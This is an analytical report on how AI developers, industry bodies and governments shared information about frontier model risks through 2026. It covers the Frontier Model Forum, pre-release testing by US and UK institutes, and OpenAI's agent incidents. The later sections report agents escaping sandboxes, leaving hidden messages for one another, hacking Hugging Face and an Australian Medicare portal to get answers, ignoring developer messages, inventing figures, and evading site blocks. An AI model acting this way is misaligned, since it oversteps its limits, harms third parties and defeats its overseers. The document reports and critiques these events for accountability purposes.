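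He described similar progress in finding real software flaws. In 2024, an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws using models available then, and Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found 20.

The benchmark scores support his argument better than the flaw counts do. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws within a few weeks, and someone who had carefully followed the earlier numbers could reasonably have expected far fewer. The counts come from projects with different aims and budgets, so they don't form a proper trend line, but they do show that AI models could already find serious flaws on their own well before April 2026.

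Meserole said policymakers had been fairly unaware of where cyber capabilities were heading, and that any surprise should be a "wake-up call". All the evidence he cited was public, but policymakers needed someone to put the forecasts, contest results and flaw counts together and tell them what to prepare for.

The Forum was well placed to inform governments because it had a mandate to do so and access to experts at six developers. But its February report described dangerous thresholds without estimating when a model might cross them. Officials might have ignored such an estimate, and the Forum could not have passed on Anthropic's unreleased test results without the company's consent. Still, if policymakers were as poorly informed as Meserole said, the Forum's public work had not reached them well enough either.

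His main recommendation was to strengthen existing channels before building new ones. He mentioned the companies' voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the Forum's agreement among its members, and the industry groups that already exchange information about cyber threats. He argued that working through people who trust each other would be faster than starting a new institution. He also wanted these channels to prioritise information officials could act on, so that important warnings would not get lost.

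Speed is a good reason to start with existing channels. But companies already had voluntary channels to the government before Mythos Preview, and Meserole's own organisation runs one of those he wants to strengthen. He did not explain what officials should have received through them before April. A regular joint forecast from the six members, sent to CAISI and the relevant committees in Congress, would be one way to fill that gap without creating a new institution.

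### Private sharing since May 2026

A forecast would still be less useful than the warnings that members can send each other. In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum gave priority to other AI companies and promised channels that include governments only "as needed". In May, the Forum was still exploring what it might share privately with governments.

The Forum has since published a method for rating jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

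Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale, developed with its Project Glasswing partners. A scale shared by rivals would be more useful to officials, who could ask any member how serious a jailbreak is and compare the answers. Executives from five of the six members praised the new framework in the announcement, which has no statement from Meta. But officials do not receive the jailbreaks themselves under the framework, and the announcement does not mention any private channel to governments.

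### The AI Safety Fund

Academics receive funding as well as documents. The Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research on frontier models. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the fund's size at more than $10 million, while the annual report gives $12 million. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

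The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. It invited researchers to the first round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, and opened the second to applications in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), described the fund as independent of its funders and said that criticizing them would not rule out a grant. Evaluators were to judge proposals on criteria such as likely impact, feasibility and the team's qualifications.

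Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund before the second round of awards that November. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a "rigorous review process" and more than 100 proposals, but does not name the reviewers. An organisation that the AI companies oversee therefore awarded grants for research on those companies' products. The Forum does not seem to have been timid in its choices. It funded Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the University of Illinois to study the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer.

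Proposals were due in January 2025, and the awards came about ten months later. In that time, developers could have replaced many of the models that applicants had planned to study.

Two of the funded projects produced tests for biological risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images. It measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts that follow the steps someone might take towards a bacterial weapon. At the end of 2025, Nemesys was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

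The Frontier Model Forum describes how both teams built their tests but reports no model's score on either, so policymakers can learn from its account how to measure the danger but not how large it is. A second-round project at Morgan State University could show the size of the danger in cybersecurity more directly, because it compares how people perform with and without AI tools. The fund limits projects to a year, so results from that round should be appearing about now.

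The grants did not give researchers privileged access to models. The first round paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed. The cybersecurity call and AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) also focused on deployed versions. A third call, AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024), was broader, allowing work on specialised biological design tools. None of these three calls offered unreleased models or versions without safeguards. They offered up to $600,000 for a biology or cybersecurity project and up to $500,000 for an agent project.

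Members of the Forum can share a lot of information with each other that the researchers they fund do not see, including unpublished jailbreaks and warnings about dangerous new abilities. These researchers usually study products that customers are already using, so they cannot warn anyone before release. The fund favours open publication, with exceptions for dangerous material, so the companies can learn from the researchers' findings.

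Academics are freer to publish, which matters if a company wants to keep a flaw quiet. They also have information that would be useful in the private channel. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how researchers combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

### The Forum's independence

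The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organisations can lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told Congress that he would not argue for specific policy measures.

The policy still leaves the Frontier Model Forum room to influence the rules its members will face. US law generally does not count testimony to Congress or replies to an agency's public request for comments as lobbying. In its May brief, the Forum wanted the companies that would have to report incidents to help define what counts as an incident. That may well be sensible, since the companies know what their monitoring can detect, but it is also what people would expect a trade association to ask for.

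The Forum's members fund and oversee it, although the founders originally planned some outside influence. The Forum's *Our purpose* promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and a board of members' representatives.

The Forum's supporters value it mainly as a place where competitors can agree on methods. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said that before the new framework, the industry had no agreed way to assess a jailbreak's impact. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said a shared approach would help organisations deal with the highest risks first. Larter and the Microsoft and OpenAI executives who also praised the framework are on the Forum's board.

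Outsiders would struggle to write the cyber report without the developers' experts, who may speak more openly to an organisation they trust. But the need for consensus limits what the Forum publishes. Its comparison of cyber thresholds includes only those on which there is consensus, and policymakers may most need to know where the companies disagree. Appointing the promised Advisory Board, with academics and former officials on it, would take little effort and give outsiders some say in what the Forum publishes.

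## Testing models before release: agreements with the US and UK institutes

If developers consent, the US and UK government testers, CAISI and UK AISI, can examine frontier models before release, which most researchers funded by the AI Safety Fund cannot do.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two American agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Grok developer that is now part of SpaceX. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had by then renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Amazon and Meta, which belong to the Forum, were not among the five companies.

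### What the companies hand over

Under the May agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

Testers need those versions because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. A copy that doesn't refuse lets them measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards or stole its weights. To test the safeguards themselves, they need a model with every safeguard switched on and enough inside information to attack it efficiently, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI lent both governments their non-public classifiers.

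In return, the companies get the findings, as they did when testers broke those classifiers. The exchange is worthwhile for a developer because skilled testers attack its safeguards and have no interest in exploiting what they find.

Lending out an unreleased model that has no safeguards is also dangerous. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, lists protections that should apply to access under a new voluntary framework. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, limits on use, nondisclosure and "insider risk", the danger that someone with authorised access steals or misuses the model. The order leaves the details to the agencies and the developers.

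UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, so the institute cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release, and it cannot fine a developer that refuses. What British officials know about an unreleased model therefore depends on the cooperation of its developer, which is usually American. The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers over frontier models under the AI Act.

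### What the UK's cyber tests found

The institute's work on hacking is the best public example of what this cooperation can produce. Its testers use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a full attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute concluded that the recent gains extended beyond one family of models.

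It then tried a much harder test. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range called Zero Energy. Designers usually plant a route through a range so that a good enough attacker will find one, but Zero Energy has no planted route. Its builders modelled the likely threats to the network and reviewed its design for security, much as a careful company would, then left the AI models to look for a way in.

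*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, and expected it to hold out for some time.

| Model | Simulated network | Result |
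|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | First model to beat it |
| GPT-5.5 | A multi-step range | Second model to complete one |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human help. In its quickest run, it needed a little over five and a quarter hours and used roughly $50 worth of computing power. The institute put the model's median cost at $168.

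Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out three conditions that favoured the models: OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the attacker a head start. A customer using the public version would face the safeguards, and many real companies would have someone looking for intruders. It is hard to judge from the totals how much the setup error mattered.

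But GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and never succeeded, so the absence of defenders alone cannot explain the result. The low cost is also worrying, because an attacker who can try a network for the price of a restaurant meal can try many, and needs only a few to be poorly monitored.

Officials were able to use the test results. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their resilience. The institute also judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Until then, outsiders had largely had to trust the company's assessment of its own product. But both models were already in public use by the time the institute published.

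### The June order and the August framework

Mythos Preview changed the US government's approach to testing. Trump took office promising to deregulate AI and revoked his predecessor's order on safety testing within days. By May 2026, his staff had drafted a new testing order.

The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. According to Lawfare, the White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for a signing ceremony, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry figures. The most prominent complaint was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump signed a version with a shorter review period twelve days after the cancellation.

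Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and other departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

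Under the order's text, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not with public release as some press accounts described, so the public could wait considerably longer.

The order shifted the lead from CAISI, which it does not mention, to the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA. They consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This brings in people with hacking experience and access to classified information. But the order designates models only for their cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen but only average at breaking into networks would not qualify. The government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine it.

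White House officials said they finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and they showed it to companies on 4 August. More than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Discussions continued about whether another meeting was needed to settle details, so the framework may not have been completely finished.

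Few others have seen the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

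The benchmark was reasonable to keep secret, since publishing a test of hacking skills would help attackers and let developers train their models for it. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify. As Semafor pointed out, a smaller developer that wasn't invited to the meeting would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, publishing it would have revealed little.

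*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the reviews will not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on such models, which they said strengthen competition and cyber defence. The best open models are also some months behind the frontier. But a check before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a danger emerges later, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

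### Does a company now need permission?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) remarks in passing that a Senate bill to require approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but it gives no legal basis for that approach. The order is evidence against this, because its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create such a requirement without a supporting statute.

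On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic in a separate letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two recently released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

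According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation under which Commerce can require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

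Both grounds were new in this setting. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and most customers use Claude remotely. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought the department had none. The regulation also concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person.

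Rozenshtein still considered the authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government later retreated, which may leave the court with little to decide.

On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

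OpenAI's experience was closer to licensing. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites both episodes as proof that the programme is voluntary in name only.

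The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but people with other politics reached the same view. A commentator who had predicted that the order would lead to compulsory approval wrote in late June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the prediction had proved correct. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

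The Center goes too far when it describes the government as punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The letter to Anthropic reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. That is a reason to worry about a product after release, not evidence that Anthropic had refused a test. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute at the time, so suspicion about its motives is understandable, but a refusal followed by a penalty would be stronger evidence of punishment.

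In the summer of 2026, the broad release of at least one major model, made by OpenAI, was delayed until the government approved it. No law required the delay, but officials had asked for it, and OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a rival. Because the framework is secret, it is difficult to know whether later models have needed the same approval. A company that defied a request would test the export-control theory in court. It might win, but its model could be unavailable for months in the meantime.

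This informal power lets officials act within hours on a danger that no legislature foresaw, and the Center itself accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. But without published criteria, neither a company nor a judge can tell whether officials are holding back a model for safety reasons or to favour a competitor. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assessed models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

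### What governments can tell the companies

Governments also have information that would help developers. A developer can see suspicious activity from a set of accounts, but an intelligence agency may know who pays the people behind them and what those people plan to steal next.

A company can't write a proper test of whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the facts that distinguish a useful answer from a useless one are secret. Government officials who know those facts can write the questions and grade the answers, and they need to tell the company only how worried it should be. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

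The June order creates a channel of this kind for cyber capabilities. Agencies are to share the results of their classified benchmark with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a company learns. They might share a score, or only the fact that a model has crossed the threshold, which would give the company little help in fixing the problem.

The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. This matters to a developer whose model has found thousands of flaws, because the developer has no authority over the companies that must fix them and may not know which flaws are in software that protects a power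 station.

Governments have difficulty sharing classified information with AI companies because it normally goes only to people with security clearances, and many of the engineers who would have to act on a warning are foreign nationals. Anthropic's foreign employees were important enough that the Commerce Department exempted them from its own restrictions after two weeks. CSET's proposal that intelligence agencies share more about foreign hackers would therefore work best if agencies wrote versions of their warnings that uncleared staff could read.

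### Where the agreements are weak

A voluntary agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The companies may not have been entirely free to choose. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had since reversed that decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Less than two months later, the institute published its results on the two Astra models.

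So access came back quickly, but Britain had little say in it. A British statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, which would give ministers some leverage. But it could hardly force an American company to send an unreleased model abroad against its own government's wishes. Two days after the reversal was reported, Conner wrote that it was unclear whether the secret US framework restricted sharing with foreign governments.

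Companies also choose what to submit and when. If a developer sends a model shortly before launch, testers have time to find obvious problems but perhaps not to build a new test for an unexpected ability. If the developer keeps training the model afterwards, the results describe a version that customers never use. The June order partly addresses this by inviting developers to come forward while a model is still in development. The 30 days give testers a decent amount of time, but that is a maximum, and a participating developer could offer less.

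Testers may not be able to keep up with developers. UK AISI's experts took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models beat it at the first attempt. OpenAI took about as long to get from the broad launch of GPT-5.6, which could not beat the range, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which always did. Once every new model beats a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. The institute must now build a harder one, probably with active defenders, while developers keep working on new models.

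The institute has been frank about its surprise. According to Faisal, it said that the models "blew through" the test, and it published the result along with the setup error, which a body more worried about its reputation might have played down. CAISI is responding to the problem of scale by cooperating more closely with industry. Chris Fall, its director, said in May that the new agreements "help us scale our work in the public interest". The agreements give CAISI better access, but three more developers also bring it more models to test, and Fall did not say in his statement where the extra testers will come from.

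More staff would not solve every problem, because government testers see only what a developer submits. Much of the trouble OpenAI's agents caused in 2026 happened during the company's own training runs and evaluations, before there was a finished product to send to CAISI or the UK institute.

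## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and what governments were told

Two of those episodes did harm outside the company. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a website run by an Australian government agency and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In both cases the agents were working on tasks OpenAI had set, and no one had told them to attack anything. OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the break-in there began, but took almost 12 weeks to email the Australian government.

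### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and relied on sandboxes to keep the models off the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They left messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and found a way through it to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and got in by combining previously unknown flaws with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed.

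According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI sees some of this, and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
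| 4–7 July | Artifactory crashes. OpenAI repairs it, tells its maker, JFrog, about a flaw and resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
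| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, the victim. When Hugging Face announced it, the company knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The announcement gave other companies a warning, but no one could ask the developer to switch the agents off. The agents kept running and spent the next few days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems.

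OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to understand what had happened, but it moved quickly once it did. It had found some stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in at Hugging Face, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. In its first public statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity and Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's side.

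OpenAI's handling of the earlier signs is harder to excuse, because responders had identified the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they thought the repairs had solved the problem, but the agents rebuilt the board by another method within days. A government was very unlikely to receive a warning that had not reached OpenAI's own incident leaders.

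OpenAI asked two outside research organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. They wrote 91 pages about that week, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report. The limit probably helped them finish by late August, but it excluded the late May sightings and the decision of 27 June, when people at OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before anyone outside the company was harmed.

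It is unclear when OpenAI told the US government. The company's description of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, but no public authority. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The FBI declined to comment that day (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Officials may have had a private call before the announcement, but the first public sign of their interest came after it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by calling for compulsory safety testing and disclosure (Carrier Management, 2026).

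### The Medicare breach

The Australian breach happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face and became public two months after it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which also lacked the public models' safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

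There the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent had reached public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government found that the agent had not accessed personal information, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

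On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the rest of the chronology, with times given in Canberra time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
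| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, using an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the reported flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm that it is |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
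| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public after a phone call with Sam Altman |

OpenAI's explanation covers the first part of the delay, but not the last 29 days. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so for up to 54 days it apparently did not know. It could have warned the agency about the flaw during the next 29 days, even though confirming a finding from such a large review takes time and OpenAI would have wanted to be sure that the agent had not taken patient records. The flaw was apparently still there when Australian staff tested for it in September, so a criminal could have used it in the meantime.

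During those four weeks, OpenAI was also publicly stating its commitment to openness. It published the Hugging Face report two weeks after recording the Medicare breach. On 5 September, five days before Services Australia received its email, OpenAI announced that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on incidents of this kind, Gizmodo reported.

Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reported Albanese's complaint that the company had taken "way too long". Albanese told Altman of his disappointment and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, also reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. OpenAI replied publicly that its models "took actions we did not intend", but this did not address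 the delay.

The Australian government also lost nine days between the email's arrival and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it. This was partly because OpenAI sent the message to the tip-off address, which would suit a security researcher who had noticed a weak point in the portal. OpenAI was reporting that its own system had already broken in, yet it evidently did not at first contact the cyber security coordinator or the AI Safety Institute. Still, OpenAI stated plainly in the email that one of its models had read internal files, and offered a briefing and evidence. An agency with a round-the-clock security centre could have read the email sooner and passed it upwards before finishing its tests.

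The emails also show that staff in Canberra feared OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. When a company chooses when to tell a government about a breach, it largely determines how long that government has to prepare.

### How OpenAI decides what to publish

OpenAI had already kept quiet about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that the company's leaders knew about it for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reason for not disclosing it, which was that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

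How OpenAI disclosed an incident depended largely on how it classified it. It treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, which has an established response process, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI saw the wiki, a website full of agents' messages, as another example of misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not want), which it had usually described in general terms in research and safety documents.

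Meanwhile, outsiders kept finding traces of the agents. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported traces at other sites, including Vanderbilt University, where the agents had requested the address of one news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests wrote the agents' queries about FBI crime data, and one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

A week later OpenAI introduced a procedure for publishing such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. They then put it on one of three tracks:

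- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- A larger investigation takes longer, with no fixed limit. This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties.

Employees who disagree with their colleagues' decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations may delay the details.

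The Medicare breach would presumably have gone on the slowest track because it involved a third party. Waiting to publish makes sense while the third party's system is unrepaired, but telling the victim privately is then more urgent, and the announced deadlines are for telling the public, not the victim. Everyone who decides what to disclose works for OpenAI, and the final appeal is to the leadership that reportedly knew about the wiki and said nothing.

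Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still conceal what it likes. But the first six reports, published on 16 September, are more candid than most corporate disclosures and quote the models' private reasoning at length. In one case, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model trying to look up earnings figures for a California county searched public code for exposed credentials to use. It failed to find the figures and invented them.

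OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. In one of the newest, for example, which OpenAI rated "critical", an internal model was trying to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked its request, the model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its reasoning. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that the automated grader scoring the model's work did not consistently flag this, and listed changes it had since made, including cutting off live internet access during training and evaluation.

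The report does not name the website or the country, and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which government ran the site. OpenAI may have told the site's owner privately, but officials elsewhere can't use the report to check whether the same model visited their sites, because it doesn't describe what to look for in their logs. Such a report is more useful to researchers who study why models misbehave than to a government trying to protect its systems.

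OpenAI did become faster at disclosing incidents. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. The company didn't discover this until September and disclosed it in October. On 6 October, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports, and OpenAI published the case ten days later. Better monitoring probably explains more of the improvement than the new procedure does.

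According to ABC News, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a security test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI's disclosure about US government websites concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau data, and the company reported no sign of a compromise. On the same day, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

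### Staff warnings and the October dismissals

A company's staff may know about a problem long before the company discloses it. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported on earlier warnings by OpenAI staff. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its August technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also said it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing.

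Ten days after that newspaper report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke company policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

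The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while trying to give an evaluator something it needs, and a company can enforce the rule for reasons that have little to do with confidentiality. An outsider would have to see the messages and the policy to decide between the accounts.

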